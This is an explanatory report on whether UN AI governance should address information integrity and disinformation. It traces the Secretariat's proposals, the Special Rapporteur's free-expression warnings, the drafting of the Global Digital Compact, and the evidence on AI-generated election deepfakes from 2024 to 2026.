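# Should UN AI governance address information integrity and disinformation?

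## The UN Secretariat's case and the first free-expression warnings, 2021 to June 2024

The United Nations uses "information integrity" to mean that everyone has access to accurate, reliable information and can express themselves freely. Since 2023 the UN Secretariat, the international staff under the Secretary-General, has argued that false and manipulated information threatens information integrity, that artificial intelligence makes such information cheaper to produce, and that the problem needs international action. The Trump administration and its allies respond that the idea invites censorship. Several free-expression experts, including some appointed by the UN, share part of that concern but do not reject the aim. Over the same years the UN has been building institutions for AI governance, and its member states have had to decide whether false information belongs on the agenda.

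### Terms, and the legal weight of UN texts

Misinformation is false information that people spread without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is spread in order to deceive or do harm. The same story can be both. If a party worker makes up a story that a polling station has closed to keep opponents at home, that is disinformation, but a voter who believes the story and forwards it to relatives is spreading misinformation.

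International law has no agreed definition of either word, and official usage varies. Irene Khan, the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression from 2020 to 2026, gave examples in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (2021). The European Commission ties disinformation to economic gain or an intent to deceive, while the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development leaves intention out. Under the second definition, the voter who forwards the polling-station story also spreads disinformation.

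Hate speech has no agreed legal definition either. The UN's 2019 strategy uses the term for communication that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity or other aspects of their identity. Such communication need not be false. Treaty law covers a narrower category, requiring states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

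How far a UN text binds anyone depends on who adopted it. A Secretariat recommendation carries the authority of the Secretary-General's office, but member states neither negotiate it nor vote on it. Member states adopt General Assembly resolutions, which gives them political weight, but with few exceptions these resolutions create no legal duties for states. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The main UN texts on information integrity are recommendations and resolutions, while the main rule on free speech is in a treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. The United States and Russia have ratified the Covenant; China has signed but not ratified it.

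### The three-part test

Article 19 of the Covenant gives absolute protection to holding an opinion. Expressing one has strong but limited protection, and Article 19(3) contains the conditions for limiting it, which lawyers call the three-part test:

1. **Legality.** The restriction must rest on a law clear and precise enough for people to know what it covers. A vague law that leaves officials to decide case by case fails.
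2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve an aim on the treaty's list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must be the least intrusive measure that achieves the aim. Khan stresses how directly the speech causes the harm, and how severe and immediate the harm is.

The right to free expression covers false statements, so stopping falsehood is not a legitimate aim in itself. To restrict a false statement, a government must show a close, concrete link between the statement and one of the listed aims.

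A law that punished publishing "false news likely to alarm the public" with three years in prison would have difficulty meeting the requirement of legality, because a journalist could not tell from the words "false" and "alarm" what she may print. Singapore's online falsehoods law, which Khan cites, has a circular definition under which a statement is false if it is false or misleading. The hypothetical law's aim is also doubtful. Protecting public order is a permitted aim, but the law punishes alarm whether or not disorder follows. Necessity is the hardest condition to meet, since the government could publish a correction or release its own data instead, and Khan regards criminal penalties as disproportionate in all but the most egregious cases. Courts in Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe have struck down laws of this kind. However, Khan accepts that electoral law may forbid falsehoods about the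 integrity of the vote, provided the ban is narrowly drafted, lasts a limited time and does not restrict political debate.

A law might require anyone who publishes a realistic AI-generated video of a real person to attach a visible notice. This also restricts expression, because it makes speakers add words they did not choose, so it has to meet the same conditions. It has a better chance of meeting them. The duty depends on how someone made the video, so no official has to rule on whether its message is true. The law can aim to protect the reputation of the person in the video or the right of voters to choose without deception. It is also far milder than removal or prison, because the video stays online.

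The labelling law can still fail the test. "AI-generated" needs a definition that separates a fabricated speech from a film whose maker used AI to correct the colours. Without an exception or a light form of notice for satire, the law would burden expression that the Covenant protects. Heavy criminal penalties would again raise the problem of proportionality, and requiring creators to identify themselves would endanger anonymous critics of governments. The state must also show that labels advance the law's aim, because otherwise they cannot be necessary. Khan did not apply the test to AI labels, but in 2021 she argued that a related type of rule, transparency and due process obligations on platforms, can help to protect human rights, whereas rules about content or viewpoint threaten them.

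### Khan's warning of 2021

The Human Rights Council, the UN's intergovernmental human rights body, appoints special rapporteurs to report on a subject or a country. They are unpaid independent experts and, as UN Geneva (2026) explains, are not UN staff. Khan therefore spoke for neither the Secretariat nor the member states when she gave the Council her report on disinformation, two years before the Secretariat made its main proposals.

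She accepted that disinformation does harm. Her examples included campaigns to suppress the votes of communities of colour in the United States, doctored photographs that a Myanmar military team posted about the Rohingya, and smears meant to drive women out of public life. She was more cautious about scale. Disinformation makes up a small part of all information in circulation, research suggested that only a small proportion of people encounter it, and she called the size of the problem contested because data were lacking. Her evidence of harm came largely from more than a hundred submissions, mostly from civil society groups and academics, which show that serious cases occur but not how common they are.

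Khan had firmer evidence on how governments were responding. At least 17 states had adopted laws against problematic information about the pandemic within a year. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, counted at least 34 journalists in jail on "fake news" charges in 2020, up from one in 2012. Egypt had prosecuted human rights defenders for "false news" after they reported on human rights there, and Bangladesh had detained cartoonists and bloggers under its Digital Security Act. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had also expressed alarm that governments in Asia had sharply increased their use of such laws against critics during the pandemic.

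Khan saw a connection between the vague definitions and the abuse. No clear line separates fact from falsehood, or an honest mistake from an intent to harm, and opinion, satire and uncertain science fit neither side. A law based on such distinctions leaves the decision to the people who enforce it, who often have their own reasons to silence critics.

Her remedy was to improve access to information. She wanted states to publish official data, protect journalists, teach media literacy and stop sponsoring falsehoods themselves. She ruled out internet shutdowns, which cut people off from the sources they need to check a rumour. She treated disinformation as a result of social crisis and lost trust rather than their cause, so suppressing it would leave those problems in place.

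Khan also gave a reason for regulation. She reasoned that because freedom of opinion is absolute, techniques that shape people's thinking without their knowledge or consent violate it. She counted opaque recommendation systems and microtargeted messages among these techniques. She therefore asked states to enforce transparency, data protection and human rights checks on social media companies, through regulators whose independence is guaranteed by law. She saw a major role for the UN's human rights bodies in keeping such efforts lawful. She left aside cross-border campaigns by states, which later became central to arguments for international action, because they were too complex for the time she had.

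### Policy Brief 8 and the UNESCO Guidelines, 2023

In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a plan for international cooperation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested a global code of conduct for integrity in public information. He developed the idea in June 2023 in *Information Integrity on Digital Platforms*, commonly called Policy Brief 8. He defined information integrity as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information, and named disinformation, misinformation and hate speech as the threats to it.

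The brief proposed a voluntary UN code of conduct for governments, platforms and others. All signatories would refrain from using, supporting or amplifying disinformation and hate speech for any purpose. Governments would guarantee a free and plural press and would not use the fight against falsehood to block legitimate opinion. Platforms would move away from business models that put engagement above human rights, privacy and safety, and would open their data to researchers. Guterres also wanted urgent measures to make the use of AI safe and responsible. Much of this overlaps with what Khan had asked for, but the first commitment depends on the term "disinformation", which she considered the most open to abuse.

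UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published its *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* in November 2023, after more than a year of drafts and consultation. The Guidelines are recommendations as well. UNESCO wants regulators to be independent of governments and companies, adequately resourced, and responsible for supervising platforms' systems rather than ruling on individual posts. It wants platforms to check how their products affect human rights, moderate content according to human rights standards in every language they serve, be open about how their systems work, provide tools for users, and let people complain and appeal.

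Free-expression groups, including Article 19, objected to early drafts of UNESCO's guidance, which covered both illegal content and content that risked significant harm to democracy and human rights. The second category was vaguely defined and included lawful speech, so a regulator could have used it much as prosecutors use "false news" laws. Critics also feared that governments without independent courts or regulators would use UN guidance to justify controlling platforms. In response to the first objection, UNESCO replaced "regulating" with "governance" in the title and tied the guidance to content that states may restrict under international human rights law, so the three-part test applies again.

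The second objection is harder to address by redrafting. Recommending an independent regulator does not create one, and a government that controls its regulator can adopt the rest of the model without that condition. Khan had already encountered this problem with Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2018, which required platforms to remove certain content that was already illegal under German criminal law. The Act did not ban disinformation, but other governments cited it when they proposed laws for removing "fake news" without a court order.

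### The Global Principles of June 2024

On 24 June 2024 Guterres launched the *United Nations Global Principles for Information Integrity*. The code of conduct had become a set of recommendations after consultations with member states, companies, media, academics and civil society. In *Remarks to Launch the Global Principles for Information Integrity*, Guterres (2024) made the Secretariat's case in strong terms, arguing that lies and hatred online fuel violence, compromise elections, cause deaths when they concern vaccines, and hamper the UN's own missions, and that AI is "supercharging" their spread. In its press release the United Nations (2024) added that 80% of respondents to a global survey of its staff said harmful information endangers them and the communities they serve. This gives the organisation a reason to care about the subject, but the survey recorded perceptions and did not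 measure the damage or AI's share in it.

The United Nations (2024) groups its recommendations under five principles:

- *Societal trust and resilience* concerns people's confidence in their sources of information, official ones included, and a society's ability to cope with manipulation.
- *Healthy incentives* concerns advertising that rewards whatever holds attention, including content designed to polarise.
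- *Public empowerment* means control over one's own data and feed, and the skills to judge what one reads.
- *Independent, free and pluralistic media* covers the safety of journalists and the finances of the news industry.
- *Transparency and research* is mostly about access to the data that platforms hold.

The United Nations gives states the most explicit legal guidance. It restates the three-part test for restrictions on expression and insists that such restrictions remain exceptional. It tells governments not to run disinformation campaigns at home or abroad, not to shut down or slow the internet, to give timely access to public records, and to be open about the demands they make of companies.

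The Secretariat's longest list of recommendations is for technology companies. It wants them to assess the human rights risks of their products before elections, pay for outside audits, give researchers data, publish government requests to remove content, and look for business models that do not depend on targeted advertising. When content breaks a platform's rules and undermines human rights, it suggests limiting the content's reach, labelling it or cutting off its revenue. It says advertisers should find out where their money goes and may use lists of outlets to advertise with or avoid. It also says news organisations should maintain editorial standards, check facts and disclose who owns and funds them.

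The Secretariat is concerned that generative AI can produce believable, emotionally effective and hard-to-detect material at scale and at minimal cost. It presents this as a risk, cites no measurements, and concedes that the full impact of AI remains unknown. It asks AI developers to build in content provenance, meaning technical records or marks that show where a piece of media came from and whether AI made it. It also asks them to work toward common labels and let users report incorrect provenance information. It wants independent researchers to be able to audit models without legal risk, and the public to be able to read the results. It says platforms and news outlets should label AI-generated material both visibly and in its metadata, and platforms should also label it in political advertising.

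Most of these AI measures, like the labelling law in the example above, do not require anyone to decide what is true. One exception is the request that developers train models on "reliable, inclusive information sources" for issues critical to public well-being. Someone has to judge which sources are reliable, and the Secretariat does not settle who.

The text defines information integrity as a property of the whole information environment, whereas the 2023 brief treated it as a property of information. In that environment, people enjoy full freedom of expression and "accurate, reliable information, free from discrimination and hate, is available to all". Including free expression in the definition answers part of the criticism, because a government that jails reporters for "false news" then damages information integrity, whatever it says about accuracy. But the definition has the same gap,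 since the text uses misinformation, disinformation and hate speech throughout without defining them and gives no procedure for deciding what counts as accurate.

How much this matters depends on how others use the text. As a recommendation it punishes nobody, and a defender can fairly reply that the same document contains both the vague words and the safeguards. But a government could borrow the vague words without the safeguards, and the history of the German law gives some reason to expect this. Article 19(3) applies to state restrictions, so it does not directly bind a platform that demotes "disinformation" on its own initiative. If officials have privately pressed for the demotion, however, the state has restricted speech without meeting the article's test. The document's best protection against that is the Secretariat's request that platforms publish such demands, which depends on the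 platforms agreeing. Three months later, member states took up the term in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI.

### Later warnings, 2025 and 2026

Khan's later reports put more weight on the power of companies. In its summary for the UN Human Rights Council, *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age* (Khan, 2025) lists weaknesses that include a surge of disinformation and hate speech, platforms' retreat from their safety commitments, and a weakened press. Khan wanted the decline in freedom of expression reversed to restore trust in elections, which is consistent with her 2021 view that open debate is the remedy.

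She presented her final report to the Council in June 2026. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, she argued that governments and a few owners of platforms and AI companies now jointly shape public information, at the expense of free expression and information integrity. She criticised companies for relaxing moderation and cutting back fact-checking without first examining the effect on human rights. She also repeated her warning that state oversight of platforms, though necessary, can become a means of suppressing lawful speech where regulators lack independence and transparency. She considers existing human rights law adequate but sees a lack of political will to apply it. Her position therefore supports UN action on company conduct, but not a new international rule against falsehood.

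The Council reaffirmed the legal test the following month. On 6 July 2026, it unanimously adopted a resolution urging governments to keep restrictions within the principles of lawfulness, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*.

Two days later it appointed Khan's successor, Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, a Mexican lawyer and former director at Article 19 (Cabadas, 2026, *ONU designa a Leopoldo Maldonado como relator especial*). His reported statements so far deal with censorship and the safety of journalists, not information integrity by name. The closest he has come to a position is a remark in a July interview that platform regulation must not become a mechanism for censoring or criminalising expression (Notisistema, *Libertad de expresión vive su mayor deterioro en 50 años*). He has since been consulting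 on his priorities for 2026 to 2029. In its reply, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, accepted that addressing harmful AI-generated content is a legitimate objective but warned that badly designed measures can damage privacy, anonymity and access to information (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur*). Maldonado's report setting out his vision for the mandate is due in 2027 (Association for Progressive Communications, *APC submission to the UN Special Rapporteur*).

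## How states wrote information integrity into UN digital and AI texts, 2023 to August 2025

While Guterres was still consulting on his code of conduct, a group of mostly Western governments wrote the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online. Canada and the Netherlands launched it on 20 September 2023, during the General Assembly's annual week of leaders' speeches. The declaration is outside the UN system and creates no legal duties, but its sponsors meant it to influence what came later. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement by Canada and the Netherlands* (2023) linked it to the development of international norms "rooted in democratic values".

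### The Global Declaration and its supporters

At a 2023 workshop on the planned Declaration, participants concluded that states needed shared definitions as well as principles, according to the Community of Democracies (2023), an intergovernmental group that supports democracy. DFAT's *Global declaration on information integrity online*, the Declaration's text as published by Australia's foreign ministry, defines information integrity as an ecosystem that produces "accurate, trustworthy, and reliable information" and exposes people to a variety of ideas. It does not define misinformation or disinformation, and neither do the Secretariat's later Global Principles.

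Most of the commitments limit what governments themselves may do. The signatories promise to keep any legislation on platforms consistent with the Covenant, support independent media and teach media literacy. They also promise not to block the internet, harass journalists or punish speech "under the guise of countering disinformation", which was Khan's main complaint about governments. Their pledge not to run disinformation campaigns covers only those with "the intent and effect" of undermining justice or democratic processes, so a government could smear a rival country's vaccine, or try and fail to swing a foreign election, without breaking the pledge.

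The signatories can only invite companies to act. They ask platforms to explain how they rank content in feeds, let users appeal moderation decisions, give researchers access to data and prevent people from making money from falsehoods. They also want "indicators of trustworthiness" for information sources, but don't say who would rate them. They warn that generative AI could spread disinformation faster and more widely, and promise to monitor it and keep their measures proportional to the risk.

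The Government of the Netherlands' *Canada and the Netherlands launch the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online* (2023) lists 32 endorsing states. Global Affairs Canada's *Information integrity online* lists 34, adding Italy and Sweden. Both lists include the United States, then under President Biden, as well as Brazil, Chile, Japan and South Korea. Most signatories are European, Kenya is the only African state, and China, India and Russia are absent. In February 2024 the United States, Britain and Canada endorsed a framework against information manipulation by foreign states. They described it as a complement to the Declaration in the Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada, United States and United Kingdom* (2024).

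The Declaration gives no role to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinates diplomacy on human rights online. Later, under Dutch chairmanship in 2024, the Coalition published a blueprint on information integrity for its members.

Brazil and the European Union addressed information integrity in other settings. Brazil held the 2024 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, and made information integrity a priority of its talks on the digital economy. It then took the subject to the UN climate summit in Belém, where on 12 November 2025 it signed a declaration on information integrity and climate change with Canada, France and other states. The declaration (COP30, 2025) asks funders to contribute to a dedicated fund that UNESCO administers. The EU relied more on legislation. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks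 to civic debate and elections, and its AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes. Both laws provide for fines, while no UN text on the subject does.

### International information security

Russia and China are concerned first with the harm information can do to a state. In 2011, together with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, they proposed an international code of conduct for information security to the General Assembly. Under the code, states would have cooperated to curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". This wording covered true information as well as false. A revised code of 2015, which Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also sponsored, changed the passage on stability to a promise not to use technology to undermine that stability. The Assembly adopted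 neither version.

In a later statement on rules for information technology, the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations still proposed that every state has a sovereign right to secure its "national information space" and govern it under its own legislation. The claim covers hacking and attacks on networks, which worry all governments, but "information space" is broad enough to include news and opinion. Cuba, which aligns itself with a like-minded group that includes Russia and China, asked for legally binding obligations when a UN working group on cybersecurity finished its work in July 2025. The statements are in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), where Australia also regrets that the working group's paragraph on international law omits human rights law.

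International information security therefore protects the state's stability, and national law sets the limits. Information integrity instead protects people's access to accurate information, and the UN's definition of it includes full freedom of expression.

Suppose that a week before an election, a foreign website publishes genuine documents showing that a minister took bribes. Under the 2011 code, the minister's government could ask other states to help suppress the documents on the grounds that they threaten political stability. But blocking them would damage information integrity as the UN defines it, because they are accurate information that voters should be able to read.

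### The Global Digital Compact, from zero draft to adoption

States set out their wishes for the Global Digital Compact on 29 February 2024, before a draft existed. According to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), the Baltic states, Slovenia, South Korea and the Holy See wanted provisions on information integrity. Ukraine wanted new mechanisms to fight disinformation, and Côte d'Ivoire wanted to stress platforms' responsibility for countering it. Russia also wanted to address responsibility for harmful content, but asked that the Compact leave out international information security. China opposed the use of AI to spread disinformation, interfere in other states' affairs or undermine their sovereignty.

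The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, who led the talks, released the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) on 1 April. The draft had a separate section on information integrity, with pledges on media literacy, public service media and access to information in crises. Four days later the United States welcomed the draft's support for platform transparency, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). The Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, focused on technology transfer, capacity building and a leading UN role in AI governance.

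The United Nations then issued three revisions in 2024: *Global Digital Compact* in May, *Global Digital Compact rev2* in June, and *GDC Rev 3* in July. Two passages changed most.

| Draft | How states must act against disinformation | What AI companies should counter |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | "consistent with human rights and freedom of expression" | risks from "AI-generated deception" |
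| First revision, 15 May | "consistent with human rights" | risks from "AI-generated deceptive information and censorship" |
| Second revision, 26 June | "consistent with international law" | harms, including hate speech and discrimination, from "AI-enabled deceptive information and censorship" |
| Third revision, 11 July | "consistent with international law" | harms, including hate speech and discrimination, from "AI-enabled content" |

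The condition on state action lost its reference to free expression and then its reference to human rights. "International law" still binds Russia to the Covenant's three-part test, but China is not a party to the Covenant and can more easily dispute what the phrase requires of it. International law also includes the rule against interfering in other states' internal affairs, which Russia and China invoke when they object to information from abroad.

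The AI passage became broader and less precise. It originally focused on deception, but by July it covered harms from any AI-enabled content, with hate speech and discrimination as the named examples. It no longer included the warning about AI and censorship that had been added in May.

In May the drafters also added a pledge to provide fact-based information as a counter to falsehoods, and replaced the promise to "counter disinformation" with one to strengthen international cooperation on it. In June they extended the information-integrity section to hate speech. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) notes that the same revision added a promise not to restrict the free flow of information in ways that breach international obligations. In July they asked UN bodies to gather evidence on how false information affects the Sustainable Development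 Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The same revision deleted a statement that manipulated information endangers international peace and security.

The drafts do not show which states sought these changes. The July deletion is consistent with Russia's request in February to keep information security out of the Compact, but that does not establish that Russia secured it. In its *EU Statement* (2024) of 1 July, the European Union regretted that the second revision had weakened the references to human rights. It gave as its example the planned advisory service of the UN human rights office, not the wording on disinformation.

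The co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a draft passes unless a state objects before a deadline. The EU, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were among those that objected. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024) identified the main disputes as internet governance, AI governance and the follow-up to the Compact, which suggests that the information-integrity section did not hold up agreement. Civil society groups were shut out of much of this stage. Three days after the deadline, the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) noted that the third revision was still not public.

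A fourth revision in late August differed only slightly. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reports that India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia were among the states that broke the silence this time, and that the objectors mainly criticised the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns.

The conflict continued to the day of adoption, 22 September. Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Compact is annexed. The amendment would have barred the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) reports that the Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and that the motion passed by 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions. The official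 record of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) confirms that the Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

Russia let the texts pass but dissociated itself from both. In *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin*, he complained that they gave non-governmental bodies too much standing, strengthened the UN human rights office and did not explicitly mention non-interference. He did not object to information integrity by name. Argentina also dissociated itself from the Compact. China, which had abstained on the Congolese motion, welcomed the Compact.

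### What the adopted Compact asks for, and how a government could misuse it

The adopted section follows the July draft closely. States promise to "promote information integrity, tolerance and respect in the digital space" and to cooperate against misinformation, disinformation and hate speech. By 2030 they are to teach media literacy, strengthen independent and public media, support journalists, and make reliable information available, especially in crises. They call on platforms to be open about content moderation and recommendation algorithms and to give researchers data. They also call on AI developers to build safeguards into training and to use labels, watermarks and certificates of origin. The Compact commits states to their own promises but only makes requests of companies, and it has no penalties.

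Almost none of these measures, which include teaching pupils to check sources and publishing data on moderation, gives a government new power over speech. The risk of censorship comes from the general promise to act against disinformation and from the neighbouring section on online safety, where states agree to adopt common standards that address "content on digital platforms that causes harm". That section covers child abuse images, which states must prohibit, but also disinformation, much of which is lawful. Free-expression groups objected to the same mixture in UNESCO's early drafts.

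In the bribery example, the minister's government would call the accurate documents forgeries, perhaps made with AI, and block the website as a measure against disinformation. The Compact contains no procedure for deciding who is right. A critic could argue that the block breaches the government's promise to respect the free flow of information. The critic would have a good case under the three-part test, but would need an independent court or international body to hear it. Where none exists, a government can use information integrity, like information security, to justify suppressing accurate information.

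Opinions differ on how far the final text guards against this. Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist quoted by Surasky, called the human rights section of the third revision "a gift to any country that seeks to evade its human rights obligations". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal organisation, found that the Compact became vaguer on human rights as the drafts progressed. But the Compact includes human rights law among its core principles, which CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now* counts as a victory for the Western approach over state control of the internet.

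Russia and Iran, the states most interested in control, fought the safeguards until the last weeks, which gives some support to CEPA's reading. They would have had little reason to do so if they considered the safeguards empty. Their resistance shows that they did not think the Compact adequately supported their own doctrine.

Platform regulation complicates the division further. According to an expert who spoke to the Coordination Center for TLD .RU, which runs Russia's internet domain, Russia's official position is that the Compact leaves global platforms to regulate themselves. Many democratic governments also want binding rules for platforms. They differ from Russia on who would enforce the rules and whether users could challenge the result, so a state's support for "platform accountability" reveals little about its aims unless the state specifies both.

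### From the AI resolution of 2024 to the AI Panel and Dialogue

The General Assembly had already addressed the subject in resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, its first devoted to AI. The United States led the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus. It lists damage to information integrity among the risks of badly designed or malicious AI. It encourages tools for content provenance, such as watermarks and labels, where technically feasible and appropriate, along with media literacy. This is narrower than the Compact's general promise to act against disinformation.

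The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024, days before the Compact's adoption. In August, it had surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries about which harms they expected to grow over the following 18 months. Damage to information integrity concerned 78% of them, compared with 74% for inequality from the concentration of wealth and power. The survey recorded experts' concerns and did not measure harm. The Advisory Body's main recommendations were also for general institutions, such as a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and none was specific to disinformation.

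States had agreed in the Compact to create both institutions. They settled the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The AI Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Each year they write a report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. They can also write briefs on particular themes.

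The AI Dialogue brings governments and other participants together for up to two days a year, first in Geneva in 2026 and then in New York in 2027. It is a forum for discussion and cannot make rules. The resolution gives it seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity to develop and use AI;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
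- compatibility between different approaches to governing it;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The resolution does not mention information integrity, disinformation or provenance. Delegates can discuss AI-generated falsehoods under "social" implications or under human rights, where the effect on free expression would also come up. They can also cite the Compact and resolution 78/265, which the resolution recalls, but recalling a text does not make its subjects part of a new body's mandate. Both institutions are limited to the non-military domain, so a state has grounds to object if the discussion turns to influence campaigns run by armed forces.

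The drafting history does not show negotiators removing information integrity or disinformation in the final months. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* listed six topics and already had no language on either subject. The third revision, of 24 June 2025, added open-source AI as a seventh topic, and the fourth, of 17 July, kept the same seven, but neither added the missing terms. Statements at the adoption do not explain the omission. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, stressed capacity building and the inclusion of developing countries, while Denmark, for the EU, stressed the Panel's independence and the participation of non-governmental groups.

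How the two bodies handle information integrity depends largely on the people who run them. The Panel's members can treat false information as one of AI's risks, and the two Co-Chairs of each Dialogue choose its main topics. States have more at stake in 2027, when the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Governments that want information integrity among those priorities will have to win agreement for it in the consultations. The fourth revision had called for a negotiated declaration at this stage, but the adopted resolution asks only for an input to that year's review of the Compact.

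## What was learned about AI-generated disinformation, from the 2024 elections to 2026

Whether addressing AI-generated falsehoods should be one of the UN's AI priorities depends partly on how much harm they do. The 2024 elections were the first large test. Countries with more than 41% of the world's population voted that year, according to Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*. Frazier (2025) recalls in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* that many election watchers feared AI tools would flood public and private channels with false information.

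The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation first among global risks for the following two years, as did the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition ranked them second, behind geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals. The Forum bases these rankings on how severe experts in business, government and academia expect each risk to be, not on measured harm. The rankings also aren't specific to AI, since the Forum lists "adverse outcomes of AI" as a separate risk, which the 2026 respondents ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten.

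The worst predictions for 2024 did not come true. In *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections*, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute that campaigns for stricter rules on election deepfakes, found no direct, quantifiable effect of AI on any election's outcome. Robocalls using a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary, and Russian operatives made deepfakes of Kamala Harris. But the Atlantic Council (2024) observed that October that audiences treated most deepfakes more like memes than credible evidence.

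This doesn't show that the effect was zero. To measure the robocalls' effect, a researcher would need to know who listened to them and which of those people would otherwise have voted. Researchers could easily miss small effects, but they would probably notice one large enough to swing many national elections.

### The Munich tech accord and what followed it

Twenty technology companies had promised in a voluntary accord to prevent such abuse. They announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The conference now lists 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X.

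The text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers realistic AI-generated audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that give voters false information about how to vote. It does not cover written text, so a chatbot that argues for a candidate falls outside it. The companies made eight commitments:

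- develop technology such as watermarks and signed metadata;
- assess their models for election risks;
- try to detect deceptive content on their platforms;
- respond to it appropriately;
- share tools and practices with one another;
- be open about their policies;
- consult civil society and academics;
- support public education.

The signatories promised only to work "toward" attaching machine-readable information and to "seek" to detect deceptive content, and they set no penalties. The Brennan Center called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" in 2024.

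A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported. Some 85% of them gave at least some information in response to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, but fewer than half reported to the accord's own website, and only 12 of 27 answered the Brennan Center's request. On average, the reports addressed about two-thirds of the commitments. Their quality varied. Google described a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, while X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" and named no specific mechanism. The Brennan Center accepted all these claims without verifying them, because the accord provided for no audits and no common measures of progress. Its figures therefore show how much companies disclosed, but are much weaker evidence of how many deepfakes they stopped.

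The accord's commitments ran only "through 2024". Separate company policies remain in 2026, and Bernard (2026) compares them in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. OpenAI and Google watermark the media their models generate. OpenAI also offers a public tool for checking images, but concedes that a determined user can remove the watermarks. Meta labels AI-generated advertising and looks for provenance data in ordinary posts, but its election statement does not cover safeguards for its own AI models. Microsoft had published no update by June, and xAI had no clear election policy. In a March letter to companies, Warner (2026) still counted the expired accord among "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms. He asked for visible watermarks, shared detection methods and a public database of manipulated media that broke platforms'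 rules.

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots with election falsehoods. The chatbots consistently disputed conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated media, even media they had made (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). In October, the center repeated its tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*). That month, senior Democrats in Congress warned companies about "backsliding" on election safeguards (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*).

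In its Global Principles and the Global Digital Compact, the UN asks companies for many of the same things as the accord, and it cannot enforce these requests either. The accord's record suggests that companies already inclined to act will respond to such requests, and that outsiders will struggle to check the rest.

### Why some researchers expected little harm

The sceptics had already published a different explanation for the quiet outcome of 2024. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study news and persuasion, answered three common fears about generative AI.

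They argued that producing more misinformation would have little effect because demand for it is limited. A small minority of people consumes most online misinformation and already has more than it can read. On quality, they pointed out that propagandists could already edit photographs convincingly but often didn't bother, since a real picture with a false caption works well on people who want to believe it. Better tools also help honest news outlets. Personalisation requires data about individuals and a way to reach them, which a text generator does not provide, and earlier studies had found that political messages, including targeted ones, usually change few minds.

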